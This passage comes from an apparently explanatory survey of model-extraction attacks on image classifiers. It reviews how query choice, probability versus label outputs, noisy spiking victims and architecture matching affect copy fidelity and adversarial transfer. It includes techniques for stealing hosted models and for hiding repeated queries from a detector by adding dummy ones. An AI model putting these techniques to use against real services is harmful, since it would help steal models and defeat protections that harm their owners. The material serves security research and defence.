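The experiments against Amazon and Google compared neural-network surrogates with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Both victim models were about 92% accurate on ordinary digits. The 2,000-query attack used random sampling and steps that reversed direction.

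| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.4% | 96.2% | 84.5% | 88.9% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.7% | 95.8% | 91.6% | 97.7% |
| 6,400 | 96.8% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 92.1% |

Eight times as many queries raised transfer by 13 points in one case but barely changed it for a logistic regression surrogate against Amazon. Amazon's documentation showed that its model was also a logistic regression, so the surrogate probably had little left to learn after 800 queries. Against Google, a logistic regression surrogate transferred better with 2,000 refined queries than with 6,400 basic ones.

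These rates are from 2016 and were measured on an easy task with a large ε. They show that the attack worked on remotely hosted models, but without a no-query baseline, they don't show how much of its success came from the queries.

### More natural images

Juuti and colleagues measured how much natural images help before adding any synthetic ones. They increased the seed set from 5 to 50 images per class, or from 50 to 500 queries for digits and from 215 to 2,150 for road signs. On digits, with only hard labels, untargeted transfer rose from about 20% to 48% and targeted transfer from 5% to 16%. Test agreement rose by 23 points, to 93%.

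Most of that gain probably came from having more images rather than from querying the victim. The victims were about 98% accurate, so an attacker who labelled 500 digits by hand would have had almost the same training set, with only about ten labels different. The seed images were also the starting points for the attacks, so changing their number changed the test as well as the surrogate.

On road signs, test agreement rose by 29 percentage points but reached only 47%. Targeted transfer stopped improving after 20 to 30 photographs per class and ended at 25%. Juuti and colleagues suspect that the extra photographs added little because the dataset contains sequences of up to 30 photographs of the same physical sign.

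Synthetic queries that step toward random classes improve targeted transfer more than they improve agreement. With ten natural digits per class, the surrogate agreed with the victim on 82.9% of test images, but only 6.5% of targeted attacks transferred. Adding 102,300 of these random-target queries raised agreement by 15 points and made targeted transfer six times as high. On road signs, about 110,000 random-target queries raised agreement by 16 points and targeted transfer by 68. A similar number of colour queries raised agreement by 31 points but targeted transfer by only 11.

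Natural images reach similar agreement with far fewer queries. With the same training method, 500 natural digits gave 93% agreement, while 102,400 mostly synthetic queries, generated by stepping away from the label, gave 96.0%. But targeted transfer was higher with the synthetic queries, at 28.3% compared with 16% for the natural digits.

### Why queries near a boundary help attacks

Agreement between a surrogate and its victim is usually measured on natural images, most of which lie far from the victim's decision boundaries. A surrogate can match the victim's labels on these images with only a rough approximation of each class, which it can learn from natural images. Small errors in its decision boundaries therefore reduce agreement very little. But an adversarial example has to cross the victim's boundary, so the same errors can make an attack fail.

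Queries near the boundary also tend to be more informative. Suppose a query has two possible answers and the surrogate's probabilities for them are accurate. If the surrogate gives one answer a 99% probability, seeing the victim's answer provides 0.08 bits of information on average. If it gives each answer a 50% probability, seeing the victim's answer provides one bit, about 12 times as much.

But queries near the boundary help only where the boundary is close to realistic images. Most line-search queries were close to the surrogate's boundary but lay between images of random static, and they didn't help the attacks.

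The direction of the steps matters too. In the earlier stop-sign example, the victim uses only redness, x₁, while a surrogate trained on natural signs relies equally on redness and eight-sidedness, x₂. If the attacker starts at (1, 1) and follows the surrogate's gradient, both values change by the same amount, giving queries such as (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). The two models give the same output for all of these queries, so the results never expose the surrogate's mistake. A query at (−0.5, 1) would expose it, because the surrogate outputs "stop" and the victim doesn't.

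Juuti and colleagues illustrated a related problem with a two-dimensional toy classifier. Each untargeted step moves a point toward the nearest other class, so if retraining hasn't changed the surrogate much, the new points start to overlap with old ones after the first step. Stepping toward a randomly chosen class instead spreads the queries out.

On digits, with the same budget and training method, stepping toward a random class raised targeted transfer from 28.3% to about 33%. Taking several small steps toward that class also raised untargeted transfer, from 77.0% to 82.6%. On road signs, random targets helped only when the attacker took several steps.

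Some of the gain may come from exploring several directions around each image rather than from the choice of class. The random-target collections reached 102,400 digits in five rounds instead of ten because they quadrupled each round, while the untargeted ones doubled.

Evidence on the best step size also conflicts. Papernot and colleagues found that tripling the step size λ from 0.1 to 0.3 cut transfer from 22.4% to 10.8% at ε = 0.25, but only from 85.2% to 82.1% at ε = 0.5. Juuti and colleagues found that larger steps improved transfer on both digits and signs. The best step size may depend on how the attacker chooses the step's direction.

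If boundary queries mainly help attacks, they should improve fidelity less, and a more recent experiment fits this. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues replaced some ordinary queries with adversarial examples crafted on the surrogate, keeping the total number of queries fixed. Fidelity changed by −3.8 to +3.0 points, with no consistent improvement.

### Queries invented by a generator

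Some attackers have no suitable images at all. In data-free extraction, they train a generator, a network G that turns a list of random numbers z into an image. Two methods from 2021, MAZE and DFME, set the generator against the surrogate. The generator tries to produce images on which the surrogate g and the victim f give different outputs, while the surrogate learns to match the victim on those images. Both work on the same quantity,

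‖f(G(z)) − g(G(z))‖,

which the generator tries to make large and the surrogate tries to make small.

To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the victim's output changes with the image. Calculating this normally requires the victim's parameters, so MAZE and DFME estimate it by querying the victim with an image and a slightly altered copy, then comparing the outputs. This uses extra queries, and it works poorly when the victim returns only its top class (a hard label), because a tiny change to the image rarely changes that class.

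Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, avoid the estimate by training two surrogates, g₁ and g₂. Their generator looks for images on which the two surrogates disagree. By the triangle inequality,

‖g₁(x) − g₂(x)‖ ≤ ‖g₁(x) − f(x)‖ + ‖g₂(x) − f(x)‖,

so if the surrogates are far apart, at least one of them must be far from the victim. The attacker has the parameters of both surrogates and can calculate the generator's gradient exactly, without extra queries. Beetham and colleagues found that this gradient was closer to the true one than DFME's estimate, and that their copies produced more transferable attacks than earlier data-free methods.

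Data-free extraction can take millions of queries. *DaST* (2020) describes an attack on an example model hosted on Microsoft Azure that took 20 million. With access only to hard labels, its untargeted attacks succeeded 97% to 98% of the time. If a direct search takes 1,000 queries per input, such a surrogate saves queries only after 20,000 inputs. *DST* (2022) uses a surrogate whose structure adapts during training, and reports higher success than other data-free methods in most of its tests.

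These methods do much worse with fewer queries. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* compared several attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 150,000 hard-label queries, using I-FGSM with ε = 8/255.

| Extraction method | Source of the queries | Untargeted transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Steps from seed images | 10.8% |
| *DaST* | Generator | 11.9% |
| DFME | Generator | 19.5% |
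| TEBA (2022) | Generator | 55.4% |
| *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* | Pretrained image generator | 70.8% |

The method in the last row uses Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to make 200,000 pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a" followed by a class name. The surrogate trains first on these pictures, with the class names as labels, and then on the victim's outputs for some of them. The surrogate was 80.6% accurate on CIFAR-10 before the first query. The term "data-free" fits this method only loosely, since Stable Diffusion itself was trained on a huge collection of real images.

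The comparison shows only how badly the older methods do with few queries. For *DaST*, 150,000 queries is less than 1% of the number used on Azure. The exact figures may also be unreliable. In the study's soft-label results for DFME, TEBA and its own method, 17 of the 18 transfer rates on CIFAR-100 are exactly one percentage point higher than those on CIFAR-10. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce that pattern.

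Later work on data-free extraction aims to get more from each query. *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (2024) reports higher transfer in most tests with 30,000 queries, where other methods used 50,000 or 250,000. Its method generates more images in what the paper calls the disputed region, where the victim's outputs are most useful for correcting the surrogate. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) instead addresses the surrogate's unstable accuracy, which occurs because the generated images keep changing during the attack. Its generator learns features that stay useful throughout the attack. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the DFHL-RS method generates images near decision boundaries and reuses them in training to save queries.

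### 45,000 queries instead of 8 million

Oliynyk and colleagues argue that attackers without data don't need millions of queries. They generated images with Stable Diffusion and had a CIFAR-10 victim model assign hard labels to 45,000 of them. The resulting copy was 78.5% accurate. Two earlier data-free attacks with hard labels had reached 84.5% and 87.9%, but each used 8 million queries, almost 180 times as many.

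Choosing the queries well further reduced the number needed. With active learning, in which the attacker uses the current surrogate to pick the most useful images to query next, 10,000 queries also gave 78.5% accuracy. Active learning was less reliable with 1,000 or 5,000 queries, perhaps because the early surrogate was too weak to guide the selection well.

Oliynyk and colleagues also tested attackers with real images. The table shows fidelity for a ResNet-34 victim and a ResNet-18 surrogate pretrained on ImageNet, with randomly chosen queries. CINIC-10 is another collection of photographs with the same ten classes.

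| Queries | Victim's own CIFAR-10 training images | CINIC-10 images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.5% | 71.5% | 66.3% |
| 5,000 | 88.5% | 82.2% | 69.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.0% | 84.7% | 73.4% |
| 20,000 | 92.4% | 87.5% | 76.2% |
| 45,000 | 93.4% | 89.6% | 77.3% |

A copy trained on 1,000 of the victim's own training images was more faithful than one trained on 45,000 generated images. An attacker might not notice the second copy's lower fidelity, because it agreed with the victim on 92.9% of other generated images.

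The study doesn't show whether copies trained with so few queries are good enough for evasion. Its only transfer test used DeepFool, with transfer rates of 0% to 16%. The diffusion study in the earlier comparison also trained its surrogate on Stable Diffusion images and hard labels, and its PGD attacks (ε = 8/255) transferred 66.8% of the time. That study used more queries, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that DeepFool was a large part of the reason for the low rates.

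### Where extra queries stop helping

The gain in fidelity from additional queries shrinks quickly. With the victim's own images, going from 1,000 to 5,000 queries added 6 points of fidelity, while going from 20,000 to 45,000 added only 1. Fidelity levelled off near the victim's accuracy of 93.6% because surrogates copy few of the victim's mistakes (21.1% here, even with a matching architecture). In Oliynyk and colleagues' comparison, increasing one data-free attack's query budget from 1.6 million to 17.6 million added less than a point of accuracy.

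Transfer can keep rising after the copy's accuracy has nearly stopped improving. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, increasing the budget from 10,000 to 200,000 queries raised the copy's accuracy from 84.2% to 87.8% and untargeted transfer from 68.8% to 99.3%. The rise in transfer probably depended on soft labels, since the hard-label attack reached only 70.8% with 150,000 queries.

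Extra queries may help little when ε is large. On road signs, Juuti and colleagues got 91% untargeted transfer from five photographs per class, so another 100,000 queries could add at most 9 points. Papernot and colleagues found that extra rounds of queries raised transfer by 3 to 9 points for ε up to 0.3 but slightly lowered it for ε of 0.4 or more.

How the attacker trains the surrogate can also cause a plateau. Juuti and colleagues traced the late rise in transfer on digits, which began after about 12,800 queries, to dropout. Surrogates trained without it may have overfitted to the synthetic images. If so, the later queries contained useful information about the victim, but those surrogates failed to learn it. The victim's answers can also limit transfer if they are noisy or contain only the top class.

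## Do probability outputs help more than bare labels?

A hard label shows which side of the victim's decision boundaries an input lies on. A soft label also shows the victim's confidence. By comparing that confidence on nearby inputs, the attacker can see which changes move the prediction toward another class, and so learn about the victim's input gradient, which the attacker is trying to match.

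Take a victim with two input values that decides whether a sign is a stop sign. It computes a score z and turns it into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which the attacker can convert back:

z = log( p / (1 − p) ).

Suppose the score rises by 3 for each unit of x₁ and by 4 for each unit of x₂. The attacker queries one image and two slightly altered copies.

| Query | Label | Probability of "stop" | Score |
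|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | Stop | 0.800 | 1.39 |
| x₁ raised by 0.1 | Stop | 0.844 | 1.69 |
| x₂ raised by 0.1 | Stop | 0.856 | 1.79 |

The score rises by 0.3 and 0.4, so the attacker learns that the slopes are 3 and 4. The labels are the same for all three queries, so they reveal almost nothing about the slopes. An attacker with only labels has to find places where the label changes. They can repeatedly halve an interval, which takes about ten queries to locate one boundary point to within a thousandth of the interval's length.

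Attackers rarely measure gradients this way, because a single gradient of a CIFAR-10 classifier would take 3,073 queries. They usually train the surrogate on the victim's probabilities instead, with the loss

−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ,

where pᵢ is the victim's probability for class i and qᵢ is the surrogate's. This loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. With a hard label, the loss is lowest when the surrogate is completely certain. If the victim gives a digit a 90% probability of being a 4 and 8% of being a 9, training on the hard label discards the hint that 9 is the nearest alternative. That hint should be especially useful for targeted attacks.

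Matching probabilities at scattered queries doesn't guarantee matching gradients, as the earlier example of a rough surrogate shows.

Labels alone don't rule out a perfect attack, because an attacker with unlimited queries could use them to map the decision boundary. Ito and colleagues point out that labels can't determine the logits uniquely, since multiplying all the logits by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged, but this scaling also leaves the decision boundary unchanged. The practical advantage of probabilities is that they provide more information per query.

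### A gain that agreement barely registers

Juuti and colleagues compared probability outputs with bare labels using surrogates trained only on natural images, before any synthetic queries. The transfer rates below are for 50 images per class.

| Victim and goal | Labels | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, untargeted | 48% | 65% |
| Digits, targeted | 16% | 20% |
| Road signs, targeted | 25% | 35% |

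Untargeted attacks on road signs already succeeded more than 90% of the time with labels, so probabilities added at most 4 percentage points.

Training on probabilities instead of labels raised test agreement by only 0 to 3 points. The two digit surrogates had almost the same agreement, but attacks from the one trained on probabilities fooled the victim about a third more often. Test agreement probably missed this difference because it checks only the top class on natural images, which surrogates already learn well from labels, while the extra information in probabilities is mostly about the victim's gradients. Juuti and colleagues did not measure gradient alignment, so their results fit this explanation but can't confirm it.

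The gain also depended on the number of images. With five digit images per class, untargeted transfer was about 20% with either probabilities or labels. Fifty images are probably too widely spaced for the victim's confidence on each one to reveal much about how its output changes between them.

Probabilities can't make up for badly chosen queries either. The line-search copies discussed earlier had access to full probabilities, but their targeted attacks on digits did no better than random noise.

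### The same attack with each kind of output

Some data-free extraction studies test the same method with both bare labels and probabilities. *DaST* also includes a no-query baseline, a surrogate trained on the true labels of the victim's dataset. The table shows transfer rates for I-FGSM.

| Victim and goal | Labels | Probabilities | No queries, real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 64.6% | 96.4% | 85.7% |
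| MNIST, targeted | 29.2% | 57.2% | 37.8% |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 28.4% | 59.7% | 59.2% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 15.3% | 20.2% | 17.4% |
| Azure digit model, untargeted | 98.4% | 96.4% | 66.3% |
| Azure digit model, targeted | 71.2% | 50.2% | 19.3% |

On the MNIST and CIFAR-10 victims, the label-only copies did worse than the surrogate trained without queries, so an attacker who already had the training data would have gained nothing from them. The copies trained on probabilities did at least as well as that surrogate, even though they were trained without any real images.

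In these experiments, probabilities also improved ordinary measures of the copy, such as accuracy. The MNIST copy was 84.0% accurate with labels and 97.8% with probabilities. The surrogate can learn what a digit looks like from a labeled real image, but it probably learns much less from a label on a generated image that resembles no particular digit.

In the Azure results, by contrast, labels outperformed probabilities by 21 points on targeted attacks. *DST* reports a similar reversal on Azure's example model, where its targeted PGD attacks succeeded 75.9% of the time with labels and 56.4% with probabilities. But on an MNIST victim the researchers trained themselves, probabilities nearly doubled untargeted transfer, from 36.2% to 70.5%.

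*DaST* attributes the reversal to overfitting, because the Azure model is simple and only about 92% accurate. Its two versions also used different training losses, and the label version kept improving for 20 million queries, compared with 2 million for the probability version. Whatever the cause, labels can't contain more information than probabilities, because an attacker who receives probabilities can always train on the top class alone.

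A more recent comparison suggests that the gap can still be large. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, switching from labels to probabilities raised untargeted I-FGSM transfer on CIFAR-10 from 70.8% to 98.7%, with 150,000 queries in each case. Targeted transfer rose from 70.7% to 88.7%. This evidence is weak because the soft-label results contain the suspicious one-point pattern described earlier. The nearly identical targeted and untargeted rates with labels are also odd, since a specific wrong answer is usually harder to get. The older methods in the same comparison gained less than 2 points on this test.

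### Where the gap has narrowed

The gap between probability outputs and bare labels is smaller for attackers who can keep querying the victim while they craft each example. In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) train a small surrogate for each image they want to alter, using the victim's outputs on about 300 images chosen for their closeness to it. The attacker crafts an example on the surrogate and tries it on the victim. If the example fails, the attacker adds the victim's output to the training data, shrinks the search region and tries again.

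The attack succeeded on all 100 test images in every setting, whether the victim returned labels or probabilities, with fewer than 500 queries per image on average. The settings differed in how much the attacker had to change the image. The table shows the average of the largest change to any pixel. ViT-B is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Dataset and victim | Labels | Probabilities |
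|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.153 | 0.122 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 0.165 | 0.144 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.061 | 0.056 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B | 0.070 | 0.050 |

Probabilities reduced the change by 8% to 29%. These percentages are more reliable than the absolute figures, because three of the ImageNet averages exceed the paper's stated search limit of 0.125. The attacker tests each example on the victim and tries again after a failure, so the 100% success rate isn't comparable with the transfer rates above and doesn't show that a copy trained on labels would succeed as often at the first attempt.

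Chistyakova and Pautov also prove that the attack must succeed within a fixed number of rounds, and the proof uses only the victim's labels. But they assume that the attacker can find an adversarial example on the surrogate in every round, even as the search region shrinks. This assumption must eventually fail if the victim has no adversarial examples near the image.

Exact extraction from labels has also nearly caught up with extraction from logits. According to Ito and colleagues, researchers first fully extracted trained deep networks from logits in 2026, the same year as the label-only extraction described earlier. But the label-only attack needs billions of queries even for small networks, so having only labels remains a serious obstacle in practice.

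### A victim whose answers vary

Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, studied victims whose label for the same input can change from one query to the next, unlike the victims discussed so far. In a spiking neural network, units communicate through brief on-or-off signals, or spikes, spread over several time steps. In their networks, each pixel of the input image produces a spike in each of ten steps with a probability equal to its brightness, so the same image produces a different pattern each time.

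Moshruba and Parsa compared these victims with conventional networks that had the same arrangement of layers. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 102,400 hard-label queries per attack. One of the four attacks was the basic method of Papernot and colleagues. The other three came from Juuti and colleagues. One takes several steps away from the current label, another takes several steps toward a random class, and the third changes the colours. Moshruba and Parsa tested transfer using I-FGSM with ε = 64/255 and averaged the results over three runs.

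Random answers limit how often any surrogate can agree with the victim. If the victim labels an image "shirt" 60% of the time and "coat" 40% of the time, a surrogate that always answers "shirt" will match a single query 60% of the time, and no surrogate can do better. Moshruba and Parsa call the average of this limit over a set of inputs the victim's output consistency:

consistency = average over x of max over c of p_c(x),

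where p_c(x) is the probability that one query of input x returns class c. They estimated it by querying each input 25 times and counting how often the most common label appeared. This slightly overestimates the limit, because even a fair coin usually gives more of one side than the other in 25 tosses.

Consistency on ordinary test images was 99.7% for MNIST, 95.9% for Fashion-MNIST and 80.9% for CIFAR-10. On random static it was 63.6%, 83.9% and 54.7%, respectively. Agreement on static was 19 points lower for the spiking victims than for the conventional ones, averaged over the 12 combinations of attack and dataset. Dividing each spiking victim's agreement by its consistency reduced the difference to 4 points. Most of the spiking victims' apparent resistance to copying therefore came from noise in their answers, which would have lowered agreement even for a perfect copy.

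Test agreement was similar for both kinds of victim in most cases, but targeted attacks often transferred much less well to the spiking victims.

| How the attacker makes queries | MNIST, conventional | MNIST, spiking | Fashion-MNIST, conventional | Fashion-MNIST, spiking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 11.4% | 1.9% | 27.9% | 5.7% |
| Several steps away from the label | 1.0% | 3.7% | 24.3% | 9.1% |
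| Several steps toward a random class | 50.3% | 15.4% | 53.7% | 21.5% |
| Colour | 6.6% | 4.9% | 12.1% | 10.5% |

With random-class queries on Fashion-MNIST, the copies agreed with the conventional victim on 80.7% of test images and with the spiking victim on 79.2%, yet targeted transfer differed by 32 points. On CIFAR-10, the copies agreed with either kind of victim on only 23% to 38% of test images, and targeted transfer never exceeded 7%. Those copies are too poor to show whether spiking networks resist extraction.

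### Asking the same question five times

An attacker can remove much of the noise by repeating each query and keeping the most common answer. Moshruba and Parsa tried this on MNIST with the basic method, querying each image five times. The repeats counted toward the same query budget, so the surrogate learned from at most 20,480 different images instead of 102,400.

| Victim and attacker | Test agreement | Untargeted transfer | Targeted transfer |
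|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, one query per image | 96.1% | 52.7% | 11.4% |
| Spiking, one query per image | 90.3% | 24.5% | 1.9% |
| Spiking, majority of five | 90.2% | 63.6% | 12.0% |

Majority voting left test agreement unchanged but raised untargeted transfer from 24.5% to 63.6% and targeted transfer from 1.9% to 12.0%, about the same as for the conventional victim. This is one of the clearest cases of transfer improving without better test agreement.

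Noise matters most near the victim's decision boundary, where a small random change can flip the label. If the victim gives its usual label 70% of the time and one other label the rest of the time, a majority vote over five answers gives the usual label 84% of the time. On ordinary MNIST digits, the usual label already appears 99.7% of the time. Voting therefore makes the surrogate's training labels less noisy near the boundary but hardly changes them for ordinary digits.

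On MNIST, the copies agreed with the spiking victim on fewer test images than with the conventional one, and noise doesn't explain the gap. The copies had exactly the same architecture as the conventional victim, which might have contributed, but the other two datasets show no similar gap. Moshruba and Parsa don't determine the cause.

The untargeted figures can overstate transfer because a random victim sometimes changes its answer even when the image stays the same. An attack counts as a success if the victim's answers on the original and altered images differ, with one query for each. On CIFAR-10, where consistency is 80.9%, at least 19% of images would count as successes even if the attacker changed nothing. This accounts for much of the 30% to 41% untargeted transfer measured there. The effect is negligible on unaltered MNIST digits but could be larger on altered ones. It may partly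 explain why untargeted transfer after voting was higher than for the conventional victim. Targeted transfer is less affected because the victim has to give one particular wrong answer.

The voting experiment also used only one dataset, one query method and one trained victim of each kind. Its result is still much larger than the standard deviations across the three runs, which were 1.7 points for untargeted transfer and 2.5 for targeted transfer.

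An attacker could learn even more by keeping the count of each label instead of only the majority label. If a victim answers "stop" in 70 of 100 repeats of the same query, its probability of answering "stop" is about 0.70, give or take 0.05. An attacker willing to repeat queries can therefore estimate a soft label from random hard labels.

### Can a service protect itself by revealing less?

Many services could return only labels, round their probabilities or add noise. Returning only labels lowers transfer in most of the comparisons above, but it rarely stops the attack. Papernot and colleagues, for example, successfully attacked commercially hosted models using only labels. Withholding probabilities also deprives honest customers of confidence scores they may use to decide which cases a person should check.

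Rounding keeps most of that information for both customers and attackers. In the stop-sign example, rounding to two decimal places gives probabilities of 0.80, 0.84 and 0.86. The attacker then estimates the slopes as 2.7 and 4.3 instead of 3 and 4, and the estimated gradient still has a cosine of 0.997 with the true one. Rounding to one decimal place gives 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, and the cosine falls to 0.8. But the attacker can compensate by taking larger steps. Lowering each value in turn by 0.5 gives rounded probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, which brings the cosine back above 0.99. Larger steps would work less well on a real network, because its slopes change with the input.

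Rounding hides more when the victim model is very confident. Rounded to two decimals, 0.998 and 0.999 both become 1.00, so the attacker can't tell which way confidence is rising. They would have to query closer to the decision boundary, where queries tend to be more useful for attacks anyway.

No defence that leaves the top label unchanged can protect a victim better than returning only labels, because the attacker can ignore everything else. In the digit experiment by Juuti and colleagues, untargeted transfer was 17 points higher with probabilities than with labels alone. If the attacker knows to discard misleading probabilities, rounding or label-preserving noise could reduce transfer by at most about that much, to 48%.

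To do better, the service has to return some wrong labels, which directly harms honest customers. Suppose it replaces the right label with one particular wrong label 10% of the time, independently for each query. A customer who sends a query once gets the wrong answer 10% of the time. An attacker who sends the same query five times and takes the majority label gets the wrong answer less than 1% of the time. The customer could do the same, but would pay five times as much for each answer.

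Random noise added to probabilities has the same weakness. Averaging n answers shrinks the typical error by a factor of √n, so 100 repeats make it ten times smaller. The service could prevent this by always giving the same noisy answer to the same input. The attacker could then average the answers to several slightly different versions of an image, although this would also blur details of the boundary that are smaller than those differences. (Experiments with noisy outputs from text models come later.)

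A service might also notice the repeated queries. The detector that Juuti and colleagues proposed measures how far each query is from the client's earlier ones and raises an alarm if the distances don't follow a bell curve. Exact repeats would produce many distances of zero, so the detector would probably flag them. An attacker can hide by adding dummy queries that make the distances look normal. In Juuti and colleagues' MNIST tests, hiding 1,600 basic queries took 14,274 dummy ones, and hiding 1,600 random-class queries took 4,764, so the attack needed about 4 to 10 times as many queries in total. But Moshruba and Parsa note that someone who owns a device with the model on it can query the model without the monitoring that a cloud service could impose, and the repeats then require little more than time.

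## Does the copy need the victim's architecture?

A service can keep its model's architecture secret as well as withholding probabilities. This may hinder an attacker, because training a copy only approximates the victim's function, and the architecture affects which approximation it finds. If a copy computed exactly the same function, every adversarial example made on it would transfer, whatever its architecture. If Ilyas and colleagues are right about non-robust features, a copy with the victim's architecture should pick up more of the same faint patterns and therefore share more of the victim's weaknesses.

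### Every pairing of five digit classifiers

Juuti and colleagues tested this with five MNIST classifiers, using each as both victim and surrogate. The simplest is a single-layer linear classifier with about 7,900 parameters. The two-layer network adds a hidden layer of 200 units. The other three also have one, two or three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and so respond to a pattern wherever it appears. The four-layer network is the MNIST victim from the team's other experiments.

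They ran the extraction ten times for each of the 25 pairings. They trained the surrogate with the victim's learning rate and number of passes through the data. They made new queries by stepping away from the current label and stopped after seven rounds, or 12,800 queries. The attacks used I-FGSM with ε = 64/255.

The team reported each mismatched pair's transfer rate as a percentage change from the matched pair's. For example, the matched pair of two-layer networks has an untargeted transfer rate of 64.6%. Switching to a one-layer surrogate lowers this by 70%, to about 19% (64.6% × 0.30). The table converts all the results to transfer rates, with the matched pairs on the diagonal.

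| Victim | 1-layer surrogate | 2-layer surrogate | 3-layer surrogate | 4-layer surrogate | 5-layer surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 99.4% | 98.7% | 64.8% | 53.0% | 61.2% |
| 2 layers | 19.4% | 64.6% | 17.1% | 15.8% | 25.2% |
| 3 layers | 11.6% | 11.8% | 78.4% | 39.7% | 36.9% |
| 4 layers | 10.1% | 15.2% | 27.3% | 36.3% | 36.2% |
| 5 layers | 5.0% | 5.1% | 10.9% | 16.8% | 15.5% |

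Of the 20 mismatches, 19 lower the transfer rate, two of them by less than 1% of the matched rate. The exception is the four-layer surrogate against the five-layer victim, whose transfer rate is 8.4% higher than the matched surrogate's, a gain of only 1.3 percentage points. Transfer rates in the team's other MNIST experiments typically varied by more than that from run to run, so the gain could easily be chance.

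The type of network seems to matter more than its exact depth. When one network in the pair is convolutional and the other isn't, the attack loses 64% of the matched rate on average. It loses only 25% when both are convolutional but their architectures differ, and the four- and five-layer networks are almost interchangeable as surrogates for each other.

The losses also depend on which network is the copy. A two-layer surrogate attacks the linear victim almost as well as a linear surrogate does, but a linear surrogate does badly against the two-layer victim. This makes sense because a network with a hidden layer can approximate a linear classifier, while a linear classifier can't reproduce a curved decision boundary. But extra depth isn't enough by itself. The convolutional surrogates are all deeper than the two-layer victim, and they lose between 61% and 76% of the matched rate against it.

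Some victims are much easier to fool than others, whatever the surrogate. Attacks built on the five-layer surrogate fool the linear victim 61% of the time but a victim with the same architecture as the surrogate only 15.5% of the time. Matching the architecture therefore improves an attack on a given victim but doesn't guarantee a high transfer rate. Attacks built on the linear surrogate fool the four-layer victim 10.1% of the time, barely more than the 7.5% that random noise achieved against the same kind of network.

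The experiment stopped at about the point where transfer began to rise sharply in the team's longer attacks, so it can't show whether more queries would make up for a mismatch. Results from Papernot and colleagues suggest that more queries sometimes can. Against Amazon's linear digit model, their neural-network surrogate started out behind the matched linear one but caught up by 6,400 queries. That may not hold for other victims, since a linear victim was also the easiest for mismatched surrogates to fool in the experiment by Juuti and colleagues.

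### Bigger copies agree more but attack less well

Test agreement followed a different pattern in the same experiment. A surrogate as complex as the victim, or more complex, almost always agreed with it at least as often as a matched surrogate did. A simpler surrogate agreed much less often, and sometimes agreed less after the synthetic queries than before. Juuti and colleagues explain that an overly simple network can't reproduce a complex classifier, however many answers it learns from.

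An attacker who wants to replace the service can therefore choose a large network without worrying much about the victim's architecture, but the same choice can make an attack that relies on transfer fail.

Studies that measure only accuracy and fidelity can easily miss this effect. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (2023) studies a setting where clients train part of a network and a malicious client tries to copy the rest, which is held on a server. The victim was a VGG-11 network trained on CIFAR-10. The surrogates had one more or one fewer fully connected layer than the server's part, or twice or half as many channels (the filters in each layer). For most attacks these changes made little difference, and the deeper or wider surrogates were sometimes more accurate and faithful. One attack, however, did much better with an exact match. The changes were also small compared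 with replacing a convolutional network with a different kind of network.

### Better theft makes the match more valuable

In *Army of Thieves*, adversarial examples made on the copy with the victim's ResNet architecture transferred to the victim far better than those made on the other four copies. The attacks used PGD with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Extraction method | ResNet copy (matched) | DenseNet copy |
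|---|---|---|
| ActiveThief, varied queries | 57.4% | 60.7% |
| ActiveThief, uncertain queries | 63.6% | 62.1% |
| Black-Box Dissector | 76.6% | 67.0% |
| *Army of Thieves* | 97.6% | 71.6% |

The advantage of matching the victim's architecture grows from zero to 26 points as the extraction methods improve. Perhaps a poor copy hasn't learned enough about the victim for the architecture to matter, while a good copy with the wrong architecture reaches a limit. The figures for the older methods come from an earlier paper, so differences between the two set-ups could explain part of the jump in the last row.

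A mismatched copy can still be very useful to an attacker. Without any attack, the victim classified 92.2% of images correctly. Adversarial examples from the matched copy cut this to 0.6%, and those from the mismatched DenseNet copy cut it to 24.4%. The stronger of two versions of BIA, a ready-made attack that needs no queries to the victim, cut it to 53.8%.

A small difference in transfer rate between architectures may not be due to architecture if each was tested with only one copy. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared two surrogates with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Their transfer rates still differed noticeably.

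### Do copies inherit a watermark?

Evidence from watermarking, a different problem, also suggests that copies of similar accuracy can inherit different amounts of a victim's unusual behaviour. A watermark is a hidden behaviour that the owner trains into a model to recognise stolen copies. In *DeepTracer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) made each watermark image by shrinking pictures from four classes and combining them. They trained the victim to give all of these images the same unlikely label. Independently trained models never gave that label, so the team treats a model as stolen if it gives the label to more than 20% of the watermark images.

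They then stole a small, VGG-like CIFAR-10 classifier by training copies with five different architectures on the victim's probabilities for CIFAR-10 images.

| Copy's architecture | Accuracy | Watermark images given the owner's label |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the victim | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| AlexNet | 83.3% | 71.5% |
| VGG-16 | 82.1% | 58.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 81.2% | 51.7% |
| DenseNet-161 | 83.3% | 42.3% |

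The matched copy and the DenseNet copy are almost equally accurate, but the watermark carried over about twice as well to the matched copy. An ordinary accuracy test would not show this difference, just as it can fail to show differences in transfer. AlexNet may have come second partly because Yang and colleagues had used an AlexNet copy to choose watermark images that survive theft.

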